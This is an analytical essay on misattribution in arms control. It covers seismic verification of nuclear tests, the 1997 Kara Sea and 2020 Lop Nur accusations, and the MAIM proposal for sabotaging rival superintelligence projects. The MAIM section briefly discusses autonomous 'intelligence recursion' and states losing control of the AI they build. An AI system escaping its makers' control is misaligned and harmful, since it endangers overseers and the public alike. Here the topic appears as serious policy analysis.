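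A tremor's depth can settle whether it was a nuclear test. Most underground tests have taken place less than 1.5 km down, and the deepest at about 4 km. British seismologists showed that a 1986 tremor near the Soviet test site came from 24 km down, deeper than anyone has drilled. But when a tremor is small and no station is nearby, analysts often cannot calculate the depth and by convention record it as zero.

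The pattern of the seismic waves is the most useful clue when location and depth do not show whether an event was an explosion or an earthquake. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction and produces strong compression waves, which arrive first. In an earthquake, two masses of rock slide past each other and produce stronger shear waves. Analysts compare the ratio of the two wave types with the ratios the same station recorded for known explosions and earthquakes in the area. Aftershocks also suggest an earthquake, although the cavity left by an underground explosion can collapse and cause a second tremor.

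A state can try to hide a nuclear test by muffling the explosion in a large underground chamber, a method called decoupling. The NNSA (2026), the American agency in charge of nuclear warheads, compares this to a stealth aircraft looking smaller on radar. The largest reduction on record was in a salt dome, where a test looked 70 times smaller than it was. Liang cites a 2012 American scientific review for an expected factor of 20 to 40 in hard rock. Sykes thought a factor of two was probably the most anyone could achieve for a test of a few kilotons at Russia's Arctic site.

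Sykes estimates that fully decoupling a one-kiloton explosion requires a chamber 28 metres in radius, a kilometre down in salt. The removal of about 92,000 cubic metres of material would have to be hidden from satellites. In hard rock, radioactive gas may also escape through cracks. However, Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, says that the Soviet Union once hid a decoupled explosion from every seismometer outside its borders.

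### A tremor under the Kara Sea

At 02:11 GMT on 16 August 1997, stations in northern Europe recorded a small tremor near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where the Soviet Union had tested its largest bombs. Within hours, the treaty's prototype data centre automatically calculated a location that was only a few tens of kilometres from the best later estimate, according to *The seismic event near Novaya Zemlya on 16 August 1997* (Ringdal, Kværna and colleagues, 1997). But the centre's first analysis also suggested that the event could have been on land and that its signals resembled an explosion's. A power surge had disabled the key station for the region, in northern Norway.

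Two days later the CIA sent senior officials a classified alert that Russia had probably conducted a nuclear test. According to *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation* (Smith, 1997), officials from several agencies met on 20 August and set out to get an explanation from Moscow. The State Department summoned the Russian ambassador to hear a strong complaint, and the senior American diplomat in Moscow delivered another.

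On 21 August Frode Ringdal, director of the Norwegian monitoring institute NORSAR, wrote in a fax to the Pentagon that the event was "quite confidently located offshore" and at least 100 km from the test site. A week later the *Washington Times* led with the suspected Russian test, quoting by name the Pentagon official Ringdal had addressed. The paper put the explosion at between 100 and 1,000 tons of TNT. Russia denied any test and said there had been an earthquake at sea.

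The evidence for Russia's explanation accumulated quickly. On 4 September the US Air Force's monitoring centre put the event about 130 km from the site, under the Kara Sea. Norwegian analysts searching Spitsbergen records found a smaller tremor from the same place, four hours after the first. Sykes corrected for Scandinavian stations' overestimates of small tremors in that area, and calculated that even if the event had been an underground explosion on Novaya Zemlya, its yield would have been only about 50 tons. Yet on 22 September, when President Clinton told the United Nations that he would send the treaty to the Senate, senior officials were still saying that the event might have been an explosion.

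The CIA's director, George Tenet, appointed four outside experts to review the case. On 4 November the agency stated that the tremor was almost certainly unrelated to the work at the test site and had not been nuclear. It would not say whether the event was an earthquake or a non-nuclear explosion. The Arms Control Association's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* contrasts this reluctance with the views of many respected seismologists. British and Columbia researchers found that the wave ratio pointed to an earthquake, but Ringdal and colleagues called the ratio inconclusive and said the data did not allow a firm answer. Still, nobody seriously disputed the location, which was enough to clear the test site.

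### Why the analysts believed it

In the months before the tremor, American satellites detected a lot of activity at Novaya Zemlya. Technicians travelled by helicopter, lowered equipment, plugged test holes and strung cables for instruments. Russia's minister of atomic energy also visited. The Russians said they were preparing subcritical experiments, which need much of the same equipment as a nuclear test. Tenet's panel agreed that Russia had carried out weapons-related experiments in mid-August.

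The activity was real, but it would have looked much the same for either kind of experiment, so it was a mistake to treat it as evidence of one and not the other. The tremor's timing then seemed to confirm the suspicion, but the coincidence was less remarkable than it looked. Stations had detected five small tremors on or near Novaya Zemlya in the eleven years since 1986. If such tremors come at random and the site was busy for four months, the chance of at least one in that period was about 14%. The same thing happened in Nevada, where a slightly larger earthquake struck the American test site as the United States prepared its own subcritical experiment.

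Some of the other evidence came from misunderstandings. An official described the waves as "very sharp", but earthquakes can also produce sharp waves. The *Washington Times* reported that monitoring equipment had indicated a depth of zero, which would rule out an undersea earthquake, but analysts had entered zero by convention because they could not calculate the depth.

American officials had also been wrong before. According to Sykes, the Defense Department had called four of the five tremors since 1986 suspicious or ambiguous, and detailed study attributed all of them to earthquakes. Two of them struck in the Arctic winter, on 31 December 1992 and 13 January 1996. None of the 42 underground tests that the Soviet Union acknowledged on the islands took place between early December and early May, which made both suspicions less plausible.

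Once it was clear that the tremor had come from under the sea, some people proposed that Russia had set off a small bomb at the test site right after the earthquake, or had planted two bombs in holes drilled in the seabed. These theories allowed people to keep suspecting Russia despite the evidence, just as Americans could keep suspecting Iraq by believing it was too good at deception for inspectors to catch.

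### Why there was no spiral in 1997

Like the yellow rain affair, the episode ended at the second of the six steps, with an accusation and no retaliation. In its diplomatic complaint, the United States told Russia exactly what it suspected, so Russia could offer an explanation, which scientists in other countries could check against their own records. Norway and Britain, both American allies, had seen the data and did not suspect a nuclear explosion. The Clinton administration also wanted the Senate to approve the treaty, so it had little to gain from proving that Russia had cheated.

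The suspected violation was also small. An explosion of 50 tons would have been far below what Sykes considered necessary for a reliable test of the first stage of a modern warhead, so it would not have created an advantage that the United States needed to offset quickly.

Sykes thinks the leaks came from people who wanted to show that nobody could verify the treaty. He is not a neutral witness, since he supported the treaty and had spent years arguing with Pentagon officials over test-ban monitoring, and he infers the motive without proving it. The CIA's statement gives a simpler reason for the first error. Policymakers expected a quick judgment, so analysts relied on the intelligence they already had, then changed their minds after more detailed work in the following weeks. That explains the alert of 18 August, but not why, in late September, officials were still describing the event as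 a possible explosion.

### The charge against China

On 30 October 2025 President Donald Trump announced that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was unclear what he meant, and some people expected nuclear explosions while others thought he was talking about missiles. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) points out that the Energy Department, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons.

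On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020, and had used decoupling to hide them. He also said China was preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. In reports since 2019, the United States had expressed concern about China's test site but had not alleged a violation.

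His colleague Christopher Yeaw gave the evidence on 17 February. A station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 tremor at 09:18 GMT on the day of the alleged test. Yeaw said it came from Lop Nur, China's test site in Xinjiang, about 720 km from the station. He saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*). He declined to say how large the test had been, or whether the United States had intelligence beyond the public seismic readings.

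The CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, had said on 6 February that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test on the day of the alleged test. On 17 February, after learning the exact time, he said that it had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart, but that the data could not establish their cause. The two statements are compatible because a network can record a tremor without identifying it, although Osugi finds the change hard to explain. Floyd said that the network could identify nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, and that both events were far below that level. The signal from a decoupled test of several hundred tonnes would also be far below it, so the network's failure to identify a test is very weak evidence that China did not conduct one.

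NORSAR also studied the signal and found strong compression waves relative to shear waves. This fits an explosion, but NORSAR warned that an earthquake can look the same when the data come mainly from one good station. It could neither confirm nor refute the charge. According to Osugi, NORSAR estimated that an explosion in close contact with rock would have needed a yield of only 3 to 15 tonnes to produce the signal. If decoupling had weakened the signal by a factor of 20 to 40, the yield could have been 60 to 600 tonnes, which is compatible with the American account.

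The evidence in the two cases compares as follows:

| | Kara Sea, 1997 | Lop Nur, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 3.9 at first, later 3.25 to 3.5 | 2.75 |
| Good recordings | Several stations in several countries | One station |
| Location | At sea, about 130 km from the test site | Estimates over 100 km from the site, but very uncertain |
| Wave pattern | Like an earthquake, or inconclusive | Somewhat like an explosion, inconclusive |
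| Time before the public charge | 12 days | More than five years |

In 1997, many stations agreed that the event was 130 km from the Russian test site, which cleared the site of suspicion. The CTBTO's coordinates for the two 2020 events are also more than 100 km from the Chinese test site at Lop Nur, and about 60 km from each other. If accurate, they would be strong evidence against a test, and against the idea that the second event was the collapse of a cavity left by the first. But NORSAR cautioned that the location is poorly constrained, so distance is a much weaker defence for China than it was for Russia.

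Rodgers and Bermudez compared commercial satellite images of Lop Nur's northern tunnels from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change, but two images of one part of a large site cannot rule out a test. Images from later years show new tunnels, drilling rigs and housing. Stone cites one analyst who thinks two recent shafts are most likely for nuclear explosions. As at Novaya Zemlya, activity at a test site may be preparation for forbidden tests, permitted experiments or both.

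Experts also disagree about the type of rock. Rodgers and Bermudez consider Lop Nur suitable for decoupling because it lies in a salt lake, whereas Liang notes that China's past tests there took place in granite and other rock, where muffling is less effective. Osugi adds that nobody has announced finding radioactive material, which would be direct evidence of a nuclear test.

### How strong the case is

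China has reasons to test. It had about 200 warheads in 2019, has about 600 now and may have 1,000 by 2030, but it has acknowledged only 45 tests, compared with more than a thousand by the United States. Explosions below 100 tons can help with safety and simple low-yield designs, according to the scientific review that Liang cites, and larger ones can help improve more compact weapons. Tong Zhao, a specialist on China's nuclear programme at the Carnegie Endowment, takes the accusation seriously and thinks secret intelligence may support it.

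*Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (Polish Institute of International Affairs, 2026) also suggests that American agencies are confident of their sources, given that members of Congress with access to the secret assessments have not disputed them. But it mentions the 1997 error and says that analysts might have mistaken a large conventional blast or a subcritical experiment for a nuclear test.

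A great deal depends on whether American analysts had some other reason to look at 22 June 2020. Kitov reprocessed the monitoring network's data for 21 to 23 June, comparing them with signals from known past events, and found 30 weak events in a region about 750 km across, centred near the test site. The official bulletin contained only one. He thinks most came from mines and other industry. His method was automatic, and no analyst has confirmed the events, but they give a rough idea of how often such events occur there.

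If ten events a day were spread evenly over that region, about one every two days would fall within 100 km of the site. If one in 20 of those resembled a nuclear explosion on a weak recording, there would be about ten suspicious tremors a year near Lop Nur even without any Chinese tests, and anyone searching several years of records would find dozens. But if a spy or an intercepted message had already pointed to 22 June, the chance of an innocent look-alike near the site on that day would be only about 3%, and the tremor would be strong corroboration. The public evidence doesn't show whether analysts found the tremor by searching the records or by checking a date they already suspected.

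The charge could also be true even if China did not mean to break the moratorium. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that a safety experiment might have produced an unexpected chain reaction, as an American safety test did in 1957, with an unplanned yield equivalent to 500 tons of TNT. If this happened in China, the government would have to admit to the event in order to explain it, like a government whose pilot has strayed over a border.

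China's foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" and said the United States was making up a pretext for its own tests. It urged the nuclear powers to renew their commitment to the moratorium.

### Testing "on an equal basis"

The charge cannot have caused Trump's order, which came three months earlier. But DiNanno mentioned the order immediately before he described the alleged Chinese tests, so his audience could easily take the alleged tests as a reason for the order. Osugi thinks the connection remains unclear, and PISM suggests that the United States may have been trying to deter China from further tests. American concern about Lop Nur goes back to 2019, so officials are unlikely to have invented it in 2026.

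Whatever the motive, an unresolved charge is useful to a government that wants to abandon restraints on nuclear testing. It can say that the restraint has already ended and that its own test would only restore equality. The accused cannot refute a claim about a muffled explosion that the monitoring network is not sensitive enough to identify, and the accuser does not have to prove it, because no court or inspector will rule on it. A charge can also become more definite without new public evidence. By 30 September 2026, the NNSA was writing that the United States had "determined" that China conducted a decoupled test.

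Testing on an equal basis is a form of tit for tat, so a government that follows it copies what it believes its rival has done, even if that belief is wrong. Suppose the United States, Russia and China each promise to match any test by either of the others, and each has a 5% chance per year of wrongly concluding that a given rival has tested. With six such judgments a year, the moratorium has about a 74% chance of surviving one year and a 21% chance of surviving five if nobody cheats. The first test made in response to a mistaken conclusion would be real and visible to everyone.

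Soon after Trump's announcement, Russia's defence minister, Andrey Belousov, proposed preparing for nuclear tests and said that Novaya Zemlya could host them at short notice. China might reasonably prepare too if it believes that the United States is looking for a pretext to test, and American satellites would then see more activity at Lop Nur. Preparations at each of the three countries' test sites can therefore prompt preparations at the others before any of them has conducted a test.

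An American return to testing would probably benefit rivals more than the United States, which has carried out 1,054 tests and has less to learn from another one than China does. Losey (2025) reports in *Experts* that specialists expected other nations to follow an American test and use the chance to catch up. This gives the United States a reason to check its evidence carefully, and may help explain why the order had not led to a known nuclear explosion a year later.

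### Where the moratoria stand

None of the three powers is known to have resumed nuclear explosions as of late 2026. The American test of 30 September in a Nevada tunnel used chemical explosives, to help scientists recognise a decoupled nuclear blast. *Here's Why Palmer Luckey Thinks the US Needs to Start Testing Nuclear* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Luckey, a defence entrepreneur, was still urging the United States to resume nuclear testing in November. But the moratorium looks weaker than it did. *Договор, не испытанный временем* (Коммерсантъ, 2026), a Russian newspaper article on the treaty's thirtieth anniversary, reports 179 ratifications but says that the Trump administration's approach has called the voluntary restraint into question. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range warheads also expired in February.

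American officials have raised the accusation privately with China on the sidelines of meetings in Geneva, New York and Casablanca, and asked it to respond, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Williams (2026) in *Trump-Xi Jinping, the nuclear dossier emerges*. In October, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the two governments were discussing visits to each other's nuclear facilities. A Chinese account of that report, *美媒：中美正讨论互访核设施可能性* (观察者网, 2026), says that China first suggested the idea, that the visits could extend to test sites, and that the talks are informal and at an early stage. China still refuses to join three-way arms control negotiations with the United States and Russia.

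A visit to Lop Nur might not settle what happened in 2020. China could choose which tunnels to show, and six years is long enough to fill in or rebuild a chamber. A visit would be more useful for judging the next tremor, especially if the visitors could bring instruments. Ringdal and colleagues made a similar proposal after 1997, to set off a small chemical explosion in the Kara Sea to show seismologists how waves travel from there.

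Two rivals have settled such a dispute before by measuring together. For years the United States accused the Soviet Union of exceeding an agreed limit of 150 kilotons on underground tests. Two of the Air Force centre's own seismologists found that the official American formula overestimated the size of Soviet explosions. But Sykes, who sat on a panel that reviewed their work, says the panel never met again after a majority agreed with them. The dispute ended only when each country set off a nuclear explosion close to the limit and let the other measure it from nearby.

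## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and the threat to sabotage superintelligence projects

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people in nearly every field. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that great powers would sabotage a project to build it before the project could succeed, and that the prospect of sabotage could deter states from starting one. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Outsiders might see little more of such a project than orders for chips, new data centres and a rising demand for electricity, whereas even a small nuclear test leaves a tremor that scientists in several countries can study afterwards. Dan Hendrycks directs the research organisation Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI.

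If MAIM worked, it would be a restraint regime. Each state would hold back from a bid for superintelligence as long as its rivals did too, and would expect them to wreck its project if it cheated. But a rival could also wreck a state's data centres because it wrongly believed that state was cheating.

### Why a rival's project could look like an attack

Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja set out the reasoning again in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics. They first argue that a state that alone had superintelligence could develop new weapons much faster than anyone else, and might even find a way to neutralise its rivals' nuclear forces. It might promise to use the technology peacefully, but Russia, for example, would not be reassured by an American promise.

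A small lead could also grow quickly. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the most dangerous step to be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research fully autonomously, each generation designing the next. A state that began one might pull away from a rival that had been only months behind. It might also lose control of the AI it created, which would threaten its allies as much as its enemies. On this view, a government could want a rival's project stopped even if it did not think the rival was malicious.

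MAIM's escalation ladder starts with espionage and moves through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres to wider hostilities. Physical attacks on data centres have already happened. In March 2026, three days after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. According to The Intercept (2026), this was the first deliberate military attack on private data centres. The buildings provided ordinary cloud computing to customers across the Middle East.

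Hendrycks and his co-authors propose several measures to make the threat less dangerous. Each deals with a different way in which it could go wrong:

| Proposed measure | What it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|
| Explain the escalation ladder in advance | A rival mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a war |
| Tie sabotage to particular activities, such as a recursion | A state attacks AI work that threatens nobody |
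| Build data centres far from cities | A physical attack kills many civilians |
| Avoid heavily fortifying AI projects | A rival takes the defences as a sign of a bid for dominance |
| Exchange information and allow inspections | A state mistakes a consumer service for a weapons project |

Under the fourth measure, states would stay somewhat vulnerable to sabotage, which they may find hard to accept. A company that tightens its security against theft also makes sabotage harder, and a foreign intelligence service may not be able to tell which the company meant to prevent.

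### Striking before the act

The name alludes to mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which a nuclear attack would bring a devastating nuclear response. Under MAIM, a state instead acts before its rival has built superintelligence, based on its judgement of what the rival is building and how close it is. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore call MAIM preemption, not retaliation, and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear development.

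This removes the safeguard of being able to wait. A government that trusts its nuclear forces to survive an attack can wait to see whether the missiles on its radar are real, and still respond if they are. Waiting is much riskier if a rival's superintelligence project could, by succeeding, make any response impossible. A state that destroys a project early also destroys some of the evidence of the project's purpose, so the state may never learn that it was wrong.

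In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the research organisation RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warn that poor intelligence about a rival's progress could lead a state to attack prematurely. They also doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter a determined rival, because stopping its project would be about as bad for the rival as having it sabotaged, with the project lost in either case.

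Suppose a successful superintelligence project is worth 100 units to a state, and rivals would sabotage 80% of attempts. If a failed attempt leaves the state no worse off than giving up, trying is worth 20 units on average and giving up is worth nothing, so the state tries. To deter it, sabotage has to do more than 25 units of harm beyond the loss of the project. An innocent state sabotaged by mistake would suffer the same extra harm and have more reason to retaliate.

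Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without stopping every attempt. A state that expects sabotage has to spend money on defences, which slows it down, and it may choose less risky research methods if its rivals threaten the riskiest ones most. But slowing a rival for a few months is a smaller benefit than deterring it, and carries the same danger of a mistake.

### Chips that look like a race

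Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), examines how such a mistake could happen. In his main example, China stockpiles advanced chips for a nationwide cloud computing service, and the United States wrongly concludes that it is surging towards superintelligence. American officials carry out their sabotage plans, and China may retaliate.

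Arnold identifies four problems with observing a rival. One is that chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest things to count but may be poor measures of progress, because a better algorithm or a way of learning from less data can matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had cost considerably less than leading American models and surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations. Someone watching only the hardware could therefore miss a real project, as well as suspect one that doesn't exist.

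Progress may also be too fast to observe in time, and the work is spread across many sites. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on the most advanced models, and more in Europe. He thinks China can monitor its rival more easily, because security at American laboratories is lax and an open society is easier to spy on. Chinese companies publish many of their models, which helps foreign observers, but their laboratories are probably harder to infiltrate. If he is right, the United States is more likely than China to act on a guess.

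His fourth problem is that spying can itself cause a confrontation. An agent who copies a laboratory's files to gauge its progress has also stolen what his own country needs to catch up, and the laboratory's government has no obvious way to tell which he intended. It may respond with more secrecy or with false information that understates its progress. If its rival discovers the deception, even true reassurances become hard to believe.

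A suspicious chip purchase may be only weak evidence that a rival is racing to superintelligence. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a secret race, and that a racing state would stockpile chips 90% of the time, while a state with ordinary plans would do so 50% of the time. The stockpile raises the chance of a race only to about 9%. If analysts also see new data centres and new power stations, and treat each as an equally strong and independent sign, they will arrive at 23%. But a national cloud service also needs all three, so the signs tend to appear together and the true figure could still be close to 9%. American officials made the same error over the Gulf of Tonkin and yellow rain, when they counted related evidence as independent.

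Even a 9% chance that a rival is racing to build superintelligence may be enough for an attack if the stakes are high. Suppose the rival's superintelligence would do 1,000 units of harm, while sabotage and its likely consequences would do 50. By the rule that Debs and Monteiro apply to preventive war, sabotage makes sense whenever the chance of a race is above 5%, and this threshold falls as the harm expected from superintelligence rises. A government that followed the rule at 9% would attack an innocent state about nine times out of ten.

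A government can also investigate further, and the case for doing so depends on how fast the rival could finish. With the same numbers, sabotage now costs 50. If an investigation would settle the question, and there is a chance r that a racing rival finishes during it, the expected cost of waiting is

0.09 × [50(1 − r) + 1,000r] = 4.5 + 85.5r.

Waiting is better unless r is above about 53%, and critics and defenders of MAIM disagree about whether it is. Hendrycks and Khoja report an objection by David Abecassis that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time to respond. They reply that most projections put the time from a recursion to superintelligence at months to years. On that timeline, even a badly frightened government would usually do better to spend a few more weeks checking, whereas on Abecassis's it might have to act on its first impression.

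Arnold fears that the two sides' calculations would reinforce each other. A state that thinks its rival suspects it of being close to superintelligence expects an attack, and may attack first. Schelling's analysis of surprise attack suggests that such a spiral need not start among rational players who know how likely each is to attack, but two governments hiding their AI research from each other would not know this.

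### Where the line is

An accuser can also be right about every fact and still punish a state that sincerely believes it has complied. Oscar Delaney and Peter Wildeford object that MAIM has no clear threshold, since AI improves by degrees. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes the feared system as one that surpasses people in all strategically important domains. Outside observers would find it hard to tell how many domains a system had yet to surpass people in, or to agree on which domains counted.

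Hendrycks and Khoja accept that "AGI" would be too vague a threshold. They prefer intelligence recursion, which they define as fully autonomous AI research, as opposed to research in which AI assists people. This threshold is clearer but still leaves room for dispute. For example, a laboratory's AI systems might choose, run and interpret all the experiments while a committee of scientists approves their plans once a week. The laboratory's government could say that people are in charge, while a rival government could say that the committee approves whatever it is given.

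They also argue that deterrence can work without precise thresholds. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without defining "sufficiently", and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Governments can clarify the threshold by talking, and if talking fails, a government can use a first act of sabotage to show the other side that it has gone too far.

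But both sides would see a blackout, so a vague threat to respond to one leaves doubt only about how much damage is too much. When the threat is against a recursion, there is also doubt about whether one is under way. Vagueness may make a government that is racing more careful, but a government that is not racing cannot tell what it would have to change to avoid sabotage.

### The race or the threat

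Hendrycks and Khoja mainly reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. Intelligence agencies already spy on foreign AI companies, and military hackers already prepare ways to disrupt them. A state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer open war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing a rival's best models. Without agreed rules, frightened governments would attack on whatever evidence they had. MAIM would add a known escalation ladder, talks about thresholds and eventually inspections.

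Proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction are right that a state can fear its rival without a published doctrine. Earlier cases also partly support their claim that governments rarely accept verification without pressure. Iraq readmitted inspectors in 2002 while American forces were gathering nearby, and North Korea opened Kumchang-ri to inspectors when it risked losing its fuel oil. But the United States still invaded Iraq, even though the inspectors had found no banned stockpiles, which shows that pressure can get inspectors in without obliging the accuser to accept their findings.

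Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state bidding for dominance is the aggressor and that sabotaging its project is self-defence. They expect international norms to become more accepting of sabotage as officials grasp the danger. But their argument justifies sabotage only if the target really is bidding for dominance. If norms shift as they expect, a government that wrongly believes a rival is doing so will find it easier to act, and its victim will find it harder to persuade others that it was wronged.

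The spiral model also casts doubt on their claim that if a rival fortifies its AI projects and refuses to negotiate after limited sabotage, other states will have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions". An innocent state would also fortify its data centres after someone sabotaged them. Take the 9% suspicion from the chip example, and suppose that a racing state would react this way 95% of the time and an innocent one 80% of the time. The reaction raises the suspicion only to about 11%. An accuser that treats it as confirmation will escalate in response to behaviour that its own sabotage provoked.

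Transparency would address most of these errors, and both sides of the argument want it, but its timing matters. With inspections in place, a state that sees a stockpile of chips can ask to visit before acting. If threats come before inspections, the most dangerous years would be those in which states are ready to sabotage each other but cannot yet check their suspicions.

### Who did it, and whether there was anything to stop

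Wildeford and Delaney also object that MAIM, unlike nuclear deterrence, could not rely on states to work out who had attacked them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM "doesn't depend on attribution", because a state will hesitate to start a project that someone is likely to wreck, no matter who.

This is a good answer to the question of who carried out the sabotage, since a state may be deterred without knowing who was responsible. But it leaves open whether the target was building what its attacker thought it was building, and MAIM depends on that completely. By the compliance condition, sabotage discourages racing only to the extent that a state that races is more likely to suffer it than one that holds back. If rivals often sabotage ordinary projects too, a government may decide it might as well race.

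The two questions combine in four ways:

| | The target was racing | The target was not racing |
|---|---|---|
| **The target knows who did it** | It understands the warning, and can negotiate or fight back | It sees unprovoked aggression by a known enemy |
| **The target does not know who did it** | It can guess the reason, but does not know whom to negotiate with | It may blame the wrong country, or take the damage for a technical fault |

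The bottom right cell is the hardest to predict. A target that mistakes sabotage for a fault will not retaliate, and Baliga and colleagues' "firewall" against escalation would hold, but the target will also learn nothing about its rival's fears. If it suspects sabotage, it will probably blame whichever rival it distrusts most. Russia might sabotage a Chinese project and leave China to retaliate against the United States, the catalytic war that Burns described. Governments that expect covert sabotage may also see it in an ordinary failure, such as a training run that crashed because of a bug.

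Hendrycks and Khoja's ladder also depends on attribution by the target. They want early sabotage to communicate growing discomfort and a readiness to go further, so the target has to know who is uncomfortable and about what. A state can hardly keep its sabotage secret and also use it as a warning. If it claims responsibility to make the warning clear, and its accusation is false, the target now has a known enemy and knows that its own grievance is justified.

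### When sabotage is the equilibrium

The discussion so far has assumed that restraint exists and that an error might destroy it. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (RAND, 2026), Philip Root examines whether there would be any restraint to begin with. He models the race as a game between the United States and China. In the simplest version, they play once and face a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but each country does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, so both choose sabotage and growth is lower.

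The payoffs have the same order as the 5, 3, 1 and 0 used earlier for reciprocity, with sabotage in place of defection. Misattribution makes no difference in such a game, because each state prefers sabotage whatever it believes about its rival's projects. Neither has a reason for restraint that a false report could remove.

Root then adds the "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated play, and the possibility of preemptive strikes. Each addition makes the rivalry worse. Repeated play makes cooperation possible in Axelrod's tournaments, but reciprocity works only if a player that defects can be punished later, and a state that wins a race to AGI may be beyond punishment.

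Cooperation becomes possible when Root includes risks that build up and threaten both countries, such as misuse of AI, its spread to others or AI that does not do what its makers intended. To see why, take the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and subtract 3 from both players whenever either of them chooses sabotage. These numbers are illustrative and not Root's:

| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
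| **The US cooperates** | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |
| **The US sabotages** | 2, −3 | −2, −2 |

Now each state should cooperate if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to cooperate, and sabotage if it thinks the chance is lower. If the United States is 90% sure that China will cooperate, cooperating is worth 2.4 and sabotage 1.6. If a false report lowers that confidence to 40%, cooperating is worth −0.6 and sabotage −0.4, so sabotage becomes the better choice. This is the crisis instability in Schelling's game. The shared danger gives both states a reason for restraint, but only while each expects restraint from the other, so a mistake about the other's intentions can lead to sabotage.

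The two-player setting leaves out features that matter for misattribution. It has no third country that could carry out sabotage and let another take the blame. The basic game also treats sabotage as a general policy, whereas under MAIM a state is supposed to sabotage only a rival that has crossed a line.

### What Stokes proposed

The idea of attacking a rival's AI projects reached a wider public in the late summer of 2026. Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, wrote *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Without predicting when or whether AGI will arrive, he assumes that it is imminent or already exists and asks what the United States and China would do in four phases: when both are pursuing it, when one is about to achieve it, when only one has it, and when both do. He warns that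 the phases may blur together if nobody can observe AGI's arrival.

His executive summary recommends a scenario exercise in which officials would work through when and how the United States might step in to keep China from reaching AGI, but it does not mention military strikes. It also recommends tracking the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading systems, opening diplomatic channels with China that cover AGI, and preparing to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first.

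Elsewhere in the report, Stokes writes that a state that has fallen behind could try to sabotage the leader's systems through infiltration or cyberattack. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes him as writing that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Conventional weapons could also destroy data centres, including in a preventive strike before China had AGI. But Stokes notes that bombing would cross a major threshold in relations between the two countries, and that planners would have to weigh the risk of a general war. He wants the government to study whether such measures are feasible, along with diplomacy and espionage, but he does not call for an attack.

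Much of the coverage presented this option as a recommendation. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, did so. The Chinese news site 观察者网 wrote in a headline that an American think tank had gone so far as to propose attacking Chinese data centres, but its summary more accurately described the report as openly discussing such strikes. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, said that hitting data centres over how China might use them in the future would be "the height of recklessness".

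A Chinese official who saw only the headline might well remember it the next time a data centre failed. The original would not be fully reassuring either, because a government that rehearses when to intervene is preparing for the possibility that it will. But an exercise could also make a mistake less likely. At an online event a week after publication, Stokes said that American agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. A government that sets its standard of evidence in advance is less likely to lower it in a panic, as long as the exercise includes cases in which the suspected project does not exist.

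### Whether China is racing

The likelihood of such a case depends on China's aims. Stokes considers four interpretations of China's policy and concludes that its approach to AGI is a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four. AGI is becoming a higher priority for the government, but it does not guide Chinese AI researchers the way it guides Silicon Valley, and it might never do so.

Other specialists give firmer answers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a powerful tool and are not aiming for AGI (Chan 2026). Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) find in *China's Embodied AI* that China is investing in robots, drones and other AI with a physical body, partly for commercial reasons and partly as a path to AGI. These views are compatible, since some Chinese researchers may pursue AGI with official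 support while the leadership cares more about using AI in factories.

The disagreement affects how Washington should interpret the next ambiguous sign. With the likelihoods from the chip example, an analyst who starts at 5% ends at 9%, and one who starts at 40% ends at about 55%, even though neither has misread the stockpile. Robots complicate this further because they have obvious civilian uses, and an observer who counts them as progress towards AGI will treat almost any modern factory as evidence of a race.

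### Making a rival's success survivable

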